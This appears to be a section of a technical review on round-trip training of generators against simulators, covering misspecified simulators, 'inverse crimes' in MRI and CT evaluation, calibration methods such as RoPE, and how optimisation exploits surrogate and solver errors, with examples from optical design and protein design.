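*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, produces correct kernels for 83% of KernelBench problems within five attempts, 7% above CUDA Agent. But Dai and colleagues report 98.8% for CUDA Agent, so the two evaluations must differ, and the figures don't show which system is better.

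Both depend on a check that tests a few inputs and allows some numerical error. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) found that common tolerances let some incorrect kernels pass, a problem covered in a later section.

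## When the simulator is wrong about the world

Suppose a scale reads 5% too high. The real process is $y = 1.05x$, but the simulator used in training is $y = x$. A generator with zero round-trip loss then returns $x = y$. In inference, a 10-kilogram parcel reads 10.5 on the scale, and the generator returns 10.5, which is 5% too high. In design, suppose an engineer wants a device with a response of 10. The generator returns $x = 10$, but the finished device responds with 10.5, which is also 5% too high. The round-trip loss is zero in both cases, so more training won't help.

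This error is there whether or not training seeks it out. (The next section covers generators that learn to find outputs on which the simulator is especially wrong.)

To see how large the error is in general, let $f^{*}$ be the real process and let $e(x) = f^{*}(x) - f(x)$ be the simulator's error at $x$. If the generator is perfectly consistent, $f(x) = y$. A device built from $x$ therefore misses its target by

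$$f^{*}(x) - y = f^{*}(x) - f(x) = e(x) .$$

In inference without noise, the measurement is $y = f^{*}(x^{*})$, where $x^{*}$ is the true object. Then $f^{*}(x) - f^{*}(x^{*}) = e(x)$, and for small errors

$$x - x^{*} \approx \frac{e(x)}{f^{*\prime}(x)} .$$

For the parcel, $e(10.5) = 0.525$ and the slope is 1.05, which gives the error of 0.5 kilograms.

Dividing by the slope matters when the process is nearly flat. In CT, the fraction of X-rays that gets through an object is $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the total attenuation along the line. Suppose scattered X-rays add 0.001 to this fraction and the simulator leaves them out. For $x^{*} = 1$, the generator returns 0.997. For $x^{*} = 5$, it returns 4.86, so the same simulator error has about 50 times as much effect on the answer. With many unknowns, the same problem affects any pattern in $x$ that the forward model almost erases, such as fine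 texture under a blur.

### Where the errors come from

Often the simulator's equations are right but a parameter is wrong, as with the scale. *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a camera whose blur or lens aberrations are unknown when the network is in use.

A simulator can also leave out part of the physics. Schut and colleagues mention scattering and beam hardening, which the usual linear model of CT omits. Beam hardening occurs because an object absorbs low-energy X-rays first, so the rest of the beam penetrates more easily than the model predicts. An MRI simulator may omit the patient's movements.

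An error in the noise model changes how much of the variation in a reading the generator treats as signal, even though $f$ stays the same. SURE's failure on the blurred detector, described earlier, is an example.

Finally, a computer solves the equations only approximately. If a quantity decays at a rate of 1 per unit of time, the exact fraction remaining after one unit is $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$. A simulator that takes ten equal steps and removes a tenth of what remains at each step returns $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$. A generator that uses this simulator to infer the initial amount will overestimate it by 5.5%, even though the decay law and the rate are correct.

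### The inverse crime

Researchers can easily miss all of these errors when they test a method on simulated data. Using the same forward model to produce the test data and train the generator is called an *inverse crime*. For example, the generator for the parcels would get a perfect score on test readings simulated with $y = x$, and a generator trained on the ten-step simulator would get a perfect score on ten-step decay data.

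Much of the evidence in this field has this weakness, including the sparse-view CT test of equivariant imaging and the MRI test of OT-CycleGAN.

MRI researchers usually test networks by *retrospective undersampling*. They take a complete scan, discard some of its Fourier coefficients and have the network reconstruct the image. If the coefficients come straight from a scanner, this is a mild form of the problem, because the noise and physics are real and only the discarding is simulated. But many public databases contain processed images instead of raw scanner data.

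Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, measured what happens when researchers turn such images back into "raw" data. Many commercial scanners enlarge an image by surrounding the measured coefficients with zeros, then combine the signals from several receiving coils into one image of non-negative brightness values. A researcher who downloads the image and takes its Fourier transform gets a full grid of coefficients, with the measured ones in the centre and artificial ones around them.

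Standard undersampling patterns keep more coefficients near the centre. A pattern that keeps 17% of the enlarged grid, a nominal sixfold acceleration, therefore keeps a larger share of the real data. With a grid twice as wide in each direction, Shimron and colleagues found that such a pattern kept 24% or 38% of the real data, depending on how strongly it favoured the centre, so the true accelerations were 4.1 and 2.6.

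They then trained and tested three reconstruction methods on knee scans with and without this padding, at a nominal fourfold acceleration. The table gives the normalised root-mean-square error, so lower is better. Two of the methods, compressed sensing and dictionary learning, are older and look for an image with a compact description. The third is a neural network.

| Method and sampling pattern | No padding | Twofold padding | Change |
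|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing, weakly central | 0.0131 | 0.0098 | −26% |
| Dictionary learning, weakly central | 0.0167 | 0.0106 | −37% |
| Neural network, weakly central | 0.0131 | 0.0081 | −38% |
| Compressed sensing, strongly central | 0.0119 | 0.0079 | −34% |
| Dictionary learning, strongly central | 0.0138 | 0.0080 | −42% |
| Neural network, strongly central | 0.0114 | 0.0068 | −41% |

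All of this improvement is artificial. It can also make comparisons between methods unfair, even when every method is tested on the same padded data. Shimron and colleagues accept that such comparisons are sometimes useful, but in their own results with the weakly central pattern, compressed sensing and the neural network tie on unpadded data, while the network's error is 17% lower on padded data.

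JPEG compression has a similar effect. At the strongest compression tested, measured errors fell by 15% to 67%, because compression simplifies both the image to be recovered and the reference image used for scoring. In one example at JPEG's default setting, the error was 30% lower even though the reconstructions looked alike.

The damage appears when a network is used on real data. Shimron and colleagues trained a network on paired examples made from padded data, and it performed 47% worse on unpadded data than on padded data. Round-trip training on the same synthetic measurements would have the same problem, because its inputs would also contain artificial coefficients.

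Even data that look like complete raw scans may be partly synthetic. Clinical scanners often skip coefficients and estimate them from the differences between receiving coils, a technique called *parallel imaging*. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, analyse tests on data completed this way. In the extreme case, the test discards exactly the coefficients that parallel imaging filled in. A method that repeats the same interpolation then gets a perfect score, whatever the true coefficients were. In their simulation of a small test object, a more typical choice of patterns reduced the predicted error only slightly. They did not measure the effect on patient scans.

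The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) recommends training only on raw data where possible. If researchers have to train on synthetic data, it says, they must test on real raw data.

### Results from a real scanner

Schut and colleagues ran such a test for CT. They used simulated foam and 2DeteCT, a collection of real scans of a cardboard tube filled with dried fruit, nuts and lava stones. One test had noisy readings from all angles, and the other had cleaner readings but only 136 X-ray views covering 136 degrees. The table also includes their hardest simulated test, which combined a blurred detector with half the angles missing. Scores are PSNR in decibels.

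| Method | Simulated, blurred, half the angles | Real, noisy, all angles | Real, limited angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection | 9.65 | 16.39 | 17.00 |
| SURE | −7.82 | 5.45 | 21.09 |
| Robust equivariant imaging | 12.33 | 28.56 | 28.50 |
| Hidden projections | 17.32 | 28.60 | 28.05 |
| Noise2Inverse | 10.45 | 33.66 | 23.77 |
| Equivariance2Inverse | 19.18 | 32.60 | 29.21 |
| Paired examples | 22.19 | 33.67 | 30.37 |

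SURE beat hidden projections on simulated data that matched its noise model, but on the noisy real scans it scored 11 dB below filtered back-projection, which involves no training. Detector blur can't fully explain this, because Schut and colleagues had halved the resolution of these readings, which reduces the blur. They suggest calibration errors or missing physics such as scattering, but the data don't show which.

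Equivariance2Inverse does better because it assumes less about the noise. It still uses a noise model when it measures the rotated image, but errors in that model have little effect. Leaving the blur out of that noise lowered the score on blurred limited-angle foam from 19.18 to 19.04 dB and made almost no difference on the real scans. An assumption about noise is therefore much riskier in SURE's correction than in the equivariance term.

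Leaving the blur out of $f$ itself does affect the images. On the simulated blurred data, Equivariance2Inverse treats the readings as if they came from a sharp detector, and its images come out slightly blurred. As with the 5% error, the generator returns the object that would have produced those readings under the assumed physics.

The real-scan scores are also limited because the reference images are filtered back-projections of 3,600 cleaner views, and so contain any errors this technique makes, including those from beam hardening. Noise2Inverse uses filtered back-projections of hidden views as its training targets, so it may be reproducing such errors without lowering its score. Schut and colleagues also used reference images to choose the weight of the equivariance term, and a laboratory without reference images would need another way to choose it.

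### Confident but wrong posteriors

A generator that returns a posterior distribution can still understate the uncertainty in its answer, because the posterior accounts only for the uncertainty in the simulator and the prior. If the simulator is written as though the scale is always accurate, the posterior won't include the possibility that the scale is wrong.

Suppose someone weighs the 10-kilogram parcel $n$ times on the faulty scale, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each reading. With a flat prior and the simulator $y = x$ plus noise, the posterior is centred on the average reading, which is 10.5 in the long run, and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n}$. If one repeats this experiment many times, the 95% intervals contain the true weight this often:

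| Readings | Half-width of the 95% interval | Intervals that contain the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 92% |
| 16 | 0.49 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.1% |

The noise in a single reading hides the problem. Taking 100 readings narrows the posterior around a value that is still 5% too high, so the user becomes more confident in a posterior that is almost always wrong.

Better training doesn't correct a simulator's errors. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2024) note in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* that a network perfectly trained on simulated pairs learns the simulator's posterior exactly. The earlier check, which counts how often the network's intervals contain the true value in simulated tests, would not reveal the problem either, because its test data come from the same simulator as the training data (the inverse crime).

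Statisticians usually call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the data. By that definition the simulated scale is not misspecified, because $x = 10.5$ reproduces the readings of the 10-kilogram parcel perfectly. Wehenkel and colleagues therefore call a simulator misspecified if its posterior differs from the true one even though the prior is correct. This is the definition that matters for inference, but applying it requires some real measurements for which $x$ is known.

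### Estimating the simulator's parameters

If the scale's gain $a$ is unknown, training $a$ in the simulator $y = ax$ together with the generator can't determine it. For any nonzero $a$, the generator can return $x = y/a$ and have zero round-trip loss, so the extra parameter only adds another degree of freedom that the loss doesn't constrain.

Weighing a known object solves the problem. If a 10-kilogram test weight reads 10.5, then $a = 1.05$. Schut and colleagues used a version of this on the real CT data by estimating the noise from a region where the X-rays passed through nothing. Unpaired examples can also help, as in the microscopy test, which used two discriminators to learn a blur kernel. If the average reading is 5% higher than the average weight in an archive, setting $a = 1.05$ makes the averages match. But if the parcels on the scale really are 5% heavier than those in the archive,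 the scale is accurate and this estimate is wrong.

Sometimes a second measurement is enough to find $a$. Adding a known 1-kilogram weight to the parcel raises the reading from 10.5 to 11.55, so $a = 1.05$. Someone who assumed $a = 1$ would infer a parcel of 10.5 kilograms from the first reading and 10.55 from the second. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) recommends looking for such contradictions between experimental conditions, then improving the simulator and repeating the calibration.

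When improvement is no longer practical, the same work describes adding a learned *discrepancy* $d$, so that

$$y = f(x) + d + \varepsilon ,$$

where a flexible model such as a neural network represents $d$. This can correct errors of unknown form, but it also makes the ambiguity worse. A reading of 10.5 could mean a parcel of 10.5 with no discrepancy or a parcel of 10 with a discrepancy of 0.5. Without known weights or a strong assumption about $d$, the data can't separate the two.

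### Randomising the simulator

Another remedy is to draw the uncertain parameters at random during training. Suppose the gain is uniform between 0.9 and 1.1, and the generator returns a single answer. The average round-trip loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_a\left[(a\,g(y) - y)^2\right], \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad g(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\,y \approx 0.997\,y .$$

The generator now turns the reading of 10.5 into an answer of 10.47, which is still 4.7% too large. The error remains because this scale is biased, and randomisation trained the generator for a scale that is accurate on average.

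It is more useful when the generator returns a posterior. Even a very precise average reading of 10.5 is then compatible with any weight from about 9.5 to 11.7 kilograms. This range contains the true weight, and more readings eventually stop narrowing it. The answer is less informative, though, even when the scale is good. The range of gains also has to include the real one. With gains between 0.98 and 1.02, the answers would run from 10.3 to 10.7, and the posterior would again be narrow and exclude the true weight.

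A generator can do better than this if its input contains information about the parameter. Given both the reading of the parcel and the reading with the extra kilogram, it could learn from training on varied scales to work out each scale's gain and adjust for it. It cannot do this from the first reading alone.

Randomisation also covers only the errors someone thought to include. Drawing the gain at random doesn't prepare a generator for scattering or for a detector that blurs its readings.

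### Learning a correction from a few real pairs

In some fields, researchers can measure the true $x$ for a small number of cases. A chemical plant, for example, can send a few samples to a laboratory even if it can't analyse its whole output. Wehenkel and colleagues designed *robust posterior estimation* (RoPE) for this situation.

1. Train a network on simulated pairs to return a posterior for $x$. One part of the network condenses each measurement into a short summary, and the other turns the summary into a distribution.
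2. For each real pair, run the simulator on the known $x$. Fine-tune a copy of the summarising part so that the real measurement gets nearly the same summary as the simulated one.
3. Match a batch of new real measurements to fresh simulated ones by optimal transport, using the distances between their summaries. Each real measurement gets a set of weights over several simulations.
4. Average the posteriors of those simulations using the weights.

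In the scale example, the network learns from a parcel known to weigh 10 kilograms that a real reading of 10.5 corresponds to a simulated reading of 10. Matching to several simulations instead of one also widens the posterior, and a setting controls how widely the weights spread. The method can leave some simulations unmatched, which helps if the prior includes cases that don't occur in the real data.

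Wehenkel and colleagues report that RoPE outperformed other methods and gave informative, well-calibrated intervals on four synthetic tasks and two real physical systems. *MA-SBI* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports much worse results for RoPE on a standard synthetic benchmark. It used the *classifier two-sample test*, which trains a classifier to distinguish samples of the estimated posterior from samples of the correct one. The classifier's accuracy is 0.5 if it can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can. With 500 real pairs, two versions of RoPE scored 0.892 and 0.903, and a simplified version did better, at 0.762.

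Part of the gap comes from the small number of measurements to match. Increasing that number from 12 to 200 improved the two scores to 0.856 and 0.863, but both were still worse than those of the posterior network without correction. *MA-SBI* reimplemented RoPE from its published description because no code was available, so errors in the reimplementation could be responsible. Still, the result shows that a correction can make a posterior worse.

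RoPE is limited by its need for a batch of new measurements. As *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out, a monitor that must respond to each reading as it arrives can't wait for 200 of them. In particle physics, *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses optimal transport to correct simulated data with control data, and reports that this removes the mismatch well enough for inference in its example.

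These methods require paired examples, which round-trip training was meant to avoid, although collecting a small calibration set may be feasible where collecting a full training set isn't. The pairs also need to cover the cases that matter. If someone calibrates the scale with parcels under 20 kilograms, the correction may be wrong for a 50-kilogram parcel. For the inside of a patient's body, there may be no pairs at all.

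### Detecting measurements that the simulator can't produce

Measurements can sometimes reveal a mismatch between the simulator and the world. Suppose we weigh two parcels separately and then together, and the simulator assumes an accurate scale, so the first two readings should add up to the third. If the scale adds 0.1 kilograms to everything, parcels of 1 and 2 kilograms read 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. Since $1.1 + 2.1 = 3.2$, no pair of weights fits all three readings exactly, and the round-trip loss can't reach zero. If the scale instead reads 5% too high, the readings are 1.05, 2.10 and 3.15, which do add up, so the error can't be detected from them.

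Noise also leaves a residual, so using the residual to detect a wrong simulator requires a threshold. An alternative is to train the network so that its summaries of simulated measurements follow a Gaussian distribution, then treat a real measurement as suspect if its summary is unlikely under that distribution.

Huang and colleagues use repeated round trips. They run the generator on a measurement, pass its output through $f$, run the generator on the result, and so on:

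$$x_0 = g(y), \qquad y_n = f(x_{n-1}), \qquad x_n = g(y_n) .$$

They then fit a curve to the changes between successive outputs,

$$\lVert x_n - x_{n-1} \rVert \approx k^n \varepsilon + b ,$$

and do the same for the simulated measurements. Here $\varepsilon$ estimates the error of the first output, $k$ describes how fast differences grow or shrink, and $b$ represents a constant bias. A small classifier uses these estimates, along with the ordinary round-trip error, to decide whether the original input was abnormal.

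The first test used an existing deblurring network, with a classifier trained to recognise images with added Gaussian noise. The classifier was 85.0% accurate on new images with the same type of noise, about the same as a large neural network trained for the task (84.5%). On salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white and which neither was trained on, the classifier was 98.0% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the large network. It also trained in about a second instead of 12 hours.

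In a second test, Huang and colleagues took three networks that sharpen low-resolution images and gave each the wrong type of picture. For the network specialised in anime drawings, the method recognised 97.1% of microscope images and 89.1% of faces as foreign. Accuracy was lower for the networks specialised in microscope images (74.3%) and faces (80.9%).

These tests changed the input while $f$ stayed correct, so they show that the method can detect unusual inputs, but not that it can detect a wrong simulator. It can't detect one if the generator has perfect round-trip consistency. The first round trip gives $y_1 = f(g(y)) = y$, so $x_1 = x_0$, and every later change is zero too. The parcel stays at 10.5 kilograms however many cycles one runs. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the changes in terms of the true error, but the bound is zero when a round trip neither enlarges nor shrinks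 differences, as here.

Invented detail in the null space passes for the same reason. If the generator adds a feature that doesn't affect the measurement, $f$ removes it, and the generator adds it again in the next cycle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss realistic hallucinations, and suggest that a person or a discriminator could look for them. Either might detect a bone with an impossible shape, but neither could detect from the image alone that a normal-looking bone is 5% too long.

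## When the generator exploits errors in the simulator

Most simulators are more accurate for some outputs than for others, and training can move the generator towards outputs that the simulator scores too highly. This is called *exploitation*, and it can make the simulator's error on the generator's outputs much larger than its average error in tests.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

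Suppose an engineer simulates many equally good designs. Each score is the true quality plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator is right on average, but the engineer keeps the design with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. With 10 designs, the highest score is too high by 1.5 on average. With 100 it is too high by 2.5, and with 1,000 by 3.2.

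Real designs differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If quality has variance $\tau^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, both normal, the expected share of the lead that comes from error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2} .$$

With $\sigma = \tau = 1$, the best-scoring of 1,000 designs scores about 4.6 above the average design, but its true quality is only 2.3 above average. Searching more still improves true quality in this case, but by only half as much as it raises the score.

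Rare, large errors are more harmful because more search can then lead to a worse design. Suppose the simulator is exact except for a glitch that adds 10 points to the score of one design in 1,000, chosen at random. The highest-scoring of 100 designs is actually about 2.3 points better than average, since probably none of them has the glitch. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is only about 1.4 points better, because it is usually an ordinary design with the glitch.

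Gradient training finds simulator errors much more effectively than random sampling. Suppose the simulator's error increases steadily in one direction of a 400-dimensional space. A random step typically changes the error by only one twentieth ($1/\sqrt{400}$) as much as a step of the same length in that direction. Even the best of 1,000 random steps increases it by only about 16% as much. A gradient step can follow the worst direction exactly, and training takes thousands of steps.

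Impossible targets also make the generator more likely to exploit simulator errors. If no real device can have a response above 9 and the engineer asks for 10, the generator can reach zero round-trip loss only with outputs whose response the simulator overestimates by at least 1.

The generator can exploit errors in the simulator without any intent to do so. The gradient of the round-trip loss contains the simulator $f$ and its derivative, but not the real process $f^{*}$, so training can't distinguish an output that works in the real process from one that only scores well in the simulator.

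### Surrogates outside their training data

Ren and colleagues found this problem in what they call the *neural adjoint*, the method that did best in their benchmark. It uses gradient descent through a surrogate from many random starting points. Without a restriction, the search often ended outside the range of the surrogate's training data, where the surrogate was very inaccurate and wrongly predicted that the designs would meet the target.

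The effect appears in an experiment with a small network that learned $\sin x$ from values of $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. In one run, the network's output stayed close to zero outside this range, which did no harm. In another, the network continued the curve as a straight line at both ends, and some searches followed those lines out of the range. Calculated with the network, the resulting solutions had an error of about 0.1, but their true error was 0.7. No training example constrained the network's output outside the range, and a test on held-out values inside it would not have revealed the difference between the two runs.

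Their remedy is a *boundary loss*. For each component of $x$, it adds

$$\max\left(0,\; |x - \mu| - \tfrac{1}{2}R\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of that component in the training data and $R$ is its range. If the surrogate learned from layers between 50 and 150 nanometres thick, a layer of 120 adds nothing to the loss and a layer of 160 adds 10. In the sine example, this removed the false solutions and cut the error to 0.004, which is the network's own error inside the range.

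The benefit varied greatly between tasks. In a ballistics task, where the goal is to choose a throw that lands at a given distance, the boundary loss cut the error from 1.39 to $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, a factor of more than five million. For a robotic arm, it cut the error from $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$, a factor of about nine. It also cut the error of tandem networks by a factor of at least 300 on both tasks, so the problem affects trained generators as well as searches that handle one target at a time.

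The boundary loss assumes that the training data fill a box. If the data fill a ball that just fits inside the box, they occupy 79% of it in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight. In eight dimensions, the penalty is therefore zero in the other 98% of the box, even though it contains no training examples. The formula also treats the surrogate as equally accurate everywhere inside the box, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge is generally untrue.

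### Checking designs with the true simulator

The *re-simulation error* measures a design with the true simulator instead of the surrogate. Ren and colleagues define it as a function of the number of tries. If a method proposes $T$ designs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for a target and the engineer keeps the best one, the error is

$$r_T = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\min_{i \le T} \lVert y - f(x_i) \rVert^2\right].$$

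The neural adjoint produces 1,000 candidates, ranks them with the surrogate and sends the top $T$ to the simulator. With $T = 1$, the simulator tests only the candidate with the best surrogate score, which is the score most likely to be inflated by selection. A larger $T$ makes it possible to reject such candidates using the true simulator.

*Inverse Deep Learning Methods and Benchmarks for Artificial Electromagnetic Material Design* (Ren, Mahendra and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure to compare methods on three optical design tasks. The table shows some of the results for a stack of graphene and silicon nitride layers (in millionths) and for an array of silicon carbide resonators (in thousandths).

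| Method | Stack, 1 try | Stack, 200 tries | Resonators, 1 try | Resonators, 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural adjoint | 1.22 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 0.30 |
| Tandem network | 4.37 | – | 1.66 | – |
| Mixture density network | 39.5 | 0.30 | 7.34 | 1.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.86 | 0.25 | 6.42 | 1.39 |

The tandem network has no entry for 200 tries because it proposes only one design. On the resonators, it beats the mixture density network and the autoencoder when each has one try, but loses to both when they have 200. On the stack, the neural adjoint leads these methods with one try, and the autoencoder leads with 200. The best method therefore depends on how many times the engineer can run the true simulator.

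Re-simulation is limited by the accuracy of the simulator. The benchmark replaces the resonator task's original electromagnetic solver with an ensemble of neural networks to make the task easy to reproduce. The 2020 benchmark does the same for a metamaterial task. The replacement there has a mean squared error of about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, and the neural adjoint reaches $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$ when scored against it. The neural adjoint's designs may differ from their targets by more than $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$ in the original solver.

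A more accurate surrogate leaves less error to exploit. In *Enhancing Inverse Problem Solutions with Accurate Surrogate Simulators and Promising Candidates*, Fujii, Fukuhara and colleagues (2023) ran the neural adjoint with three surrogates of increasing size and trained the largest on four times as much data. The table compares each surrogate's error on held-out examples with the re-simulation error of the designs, using one try. The shell task involves a spherical nanoparticle with alternating layers. Errors are in millionths for the stack and thousandths for the shell.

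| Surrogate | Stack, surrogate error | Stack, design error | Shell, surrogate error | Shell, design error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Large | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.123 |

In five of the six cases, the designs' error was lower than the surrogate's average error, so optimisation doesn't always magnify the error. The conditions were favourable, because a boundary loss kept the designs near the training data and every target came from an existing design, so it was achievable. In the sixth case, the design error was almost three times the surrogate's error. Exploitation could be the reason, but so could the search's slow convergence on this task.

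Fujii and colleagues also found that as the search lowered the surrogate loss, the re-simulation error fell too, until the loss was about as small as the surrogate's error on held-out examples. Below that, a lower loss no longer indicated a better design.

### Numerical simulators can be exploited too

A solver based on physical equations has no training data to leave, but it still approximates. A vibrating spring shows how an optimiser could use this. Suppose the simulator advances time in steps of $h$, with position $x$ and velocity $v$ updated by the simplest rule,

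$$x_{\text{new}} = x + hv, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v - h\omega^2 x ,$$

where $\omega$ increases with the spring's stiffness. The energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2x^2$, and substituting the rule shows that each step multiplies it by exactly $1 + h^2\omega^2$. A real spring's energy would stay constant or fall.

With a time step of $h = 0.01$ seconds and $\omega = 1$ per second, the false energy gain after one second is 1%, which a test could easily miss. With $\omega = 20$, the energy grows 50-fold in the same time. If the generator designs jumping robots and the reward is the height of the jump, training would push it towards stiff springs, because the false energy would make the robot jump higher. Halving the time step exposes the error, because the gain falls from 50-fold to about 7-fold, while a real effect would barely change. Better integration rules avoid this particular fault.

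A generator can also exploit errors in how the simulator handles contact between objects. An object moving at 10 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in a step of 0.01 seconds, so it can pass through a 5-centimetre wall without the simulator detecting contact. If the object instead ends a step inside the wall, a simulator that pushes overlapping objects apart may throw it out with more energy than it had before. In optics, a grid with 10-nanometre cells can't represent a 2-nanometre gap correctly, so the simulator's score for a design full of such gaps is unreliable. Formulas are also valid only within certain ranges. A linear spring model, for example, puts no limit on the energy a robot can store by stretching a spring, even past the length at which a real one would break.

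In one documented case from protein design, designs optimised against a physics-based score failed when they were made. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and designers look for a sequence that will fold into the shape they want. The program Rosetta searches for the sequence with the lowest calculated energy. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, used it to design proteins that assemble into rings of five or six copies. When they made the proteins in bacteria, 40% were soluble, and they could not confirm that any had the right number of copies.

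A second set of proteins used sequences from ProteinMPNN, a neural network that proposes a sequence for a given backbone (the path of the chain through space). Of these proteins, 88% were soluble and 27.7% had the right number of copies. The Rosetta failures would be expected if the search had exploited errors in the energy calculation, but a calculation that was equally inaccurate for all sequences could also produce failures.

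### Proteins optimised against AlphaFold2

Designs optimised against AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, provide stronger evidence of exploitation. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) started with random sequences and changed them step by step, keeping changes that raised AlphaFold2's prediction confidence and made the predicted assembly more symmetric. Most successful searches took a few hundred steps. They trained no generator, but the search optimised against the verifier just as training a generator would.

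Researchers made 150 of the high-scoring designs in bacteria. Almost none produced a useful amount of soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the expected number of copies and the expected type of structure.

Wicky and colleagues then kept some of the backbones and used ProteinMPNN to replace their sequences. They generated 24 to 48 sequences for each backbone and used AlphaFold2 only to filter them, so there was far less opportunity to exploit its errors. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 expressed well, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre, and at least 21 assembled with the right number of copies. Dauparas and colleagues describe the same experiment but count 73 soluble proteins. Seven crystal structures differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The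 original search had therefore found backbones that real proteins could adopt, but its sequences for them were unusable.

Wicky and colleagues suspect that the original sequences were *adversarial*, meaning they produced confident predictions despite having unrealistic physical properties. Results from a second structure predictor, an updated version of RoseTTAFold, support this. It confidently predicted the structures of almost all the redesigned sequences but failed to do so for most of the original ones.

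However, AlphaFold2 predicts structure, not solubility. Some of the originals may have failed because the score didn't reward solubility, in which case the score was incomplete even if the predicted structure was right. ProteinMPNN learned from proteins whose structures researchers had determined, so it probably favours sequences that are practical to make. The experiment can't separate this advantage from the effect of removing adversarial sequences.

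The outcome also depends on the predictor and the type of protein. The review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes* reports that 62 of 129 designs were soluble in earlier work that used the same kind of search with a different network, trRosetta. By contrast, *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* reports failures among β-solenoids, a family of coiled proteins, despite high AlphaFold2 confidence. The β-solenoid searches often converged within five generations, much faster than searches for other solenoids. This speed may have been an early sign that repetitive sequences could too easily get high confidence scores from AlphaFold2.

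Later methods continued to optimise against AlphaFold2 but added safeguards. BindCraft designs *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes its three stages:

1. Backpropagate through the version of AlphaFold2 for protein complexes to optimise the binder's sequence and position.
2. Replace the amino acids away from the contact surface, using ProteinMPNN or a variant trained for solubility.
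3. Predict the result with the single-chain version of AlphaFold2, which never saw protein complexes in training, and reject designs that fail this or several other tests.

*One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) reports experimental success rates of 10% to 100%. BindCraft optimises a sequence against AlphaFold2 by gradient descent, then redesigns the protein outside the contact surface and filters the results. Because the contact surface keeps its optimised sequence, these successes show that optimisation against AlphaFold2 can yield working proteins. The overall success rate doesn't show how much redesign and filtering each contribute.

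### Penalties for uncertainty

The boundary loss penalises designs outside the training range, regardless of how uncertain the surrogate is there. An *ensemble* of several separately trained surrogates can estimate that uncertainty more directly, because the spread of their predictions indicates where they are unreliable.

Diaw, De Pascuale and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas*, trained five networks to predict temperature and density at the edge of a fusion plasma. They flagged a prediction when the networks disagreed by more than a threshold set using errors on held-out data. They flagged about 13% of points at one of the surfaces that the plasma strikes, compared with 3% at another. The temperature predictions were also least accurate at the first surface, so disagreement did indicate error in this test.

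But the test used ordinary simulation runs, not points chosen by an optimiser. An optimiser that lowers the loss averaged over five networks favours designs on which all five are wrong in the same direction, and disagreement between the networks can't reveal these shared errors. Networks with the same architecture and overlapping training data are likely to have some errors in common.

A *conservative score* subtracts a multiple of the spread from the average prediction. If design A has a predicted quality of 10 with a spread of 3, and design B has 9 with a spread of 0.5, subtracting the spread gives 7 and 8.5, so B ranks higher. In the earlier example, where all the designs had the same uncertainty, subtracting it would lower every score equally, and the same overrated design would still score highest. The method works only if the spread is larger where the error is larger.

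Ren and colleagues point out that one can similarly interpret their boundary loss as an uncertainty that is constant inside the training range and grows outside it. Their results therefore support at least this crude form of conservatism, but they don't show that a more detailed estimate of uncertainty would protect designs inside the range. Conservatism can also reject an unusual design that really works.

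The divergence penalty described earlier applies the same idea by keeping a pretrained generator's outputs close to real examples. Like the boundary loss, it helps only if the verifier is accurate near those examples.

### Simulating what the generator produces

Another defence is to run the true simulator on the generator's outputs and add the results to the surrogate's training data. If the generator has found a false solution, the new data correct the surrogate at that point. The generator may then find another error, so this usually takes several rounds. Diaw and colleagues propose using disagreement in their ensemble to choose new simulations, which saves time because a single run can take several hours. But this can miss points where the networks agree on a wrong answer, and a generator could settle on one of them.

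Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Invisible Electromagnetic Scattering Amplifier*, use the true simulator in the training loop itself. They first train an ordinary tandem network with a surrogate that has learned from 50,000 simulated structures. In a second phase, a real solver computes the response $f(x)$ of each proposed structure, and the surrogate $\hat{f}$ supplies only the derivative. The signal passed back to the generator becomes

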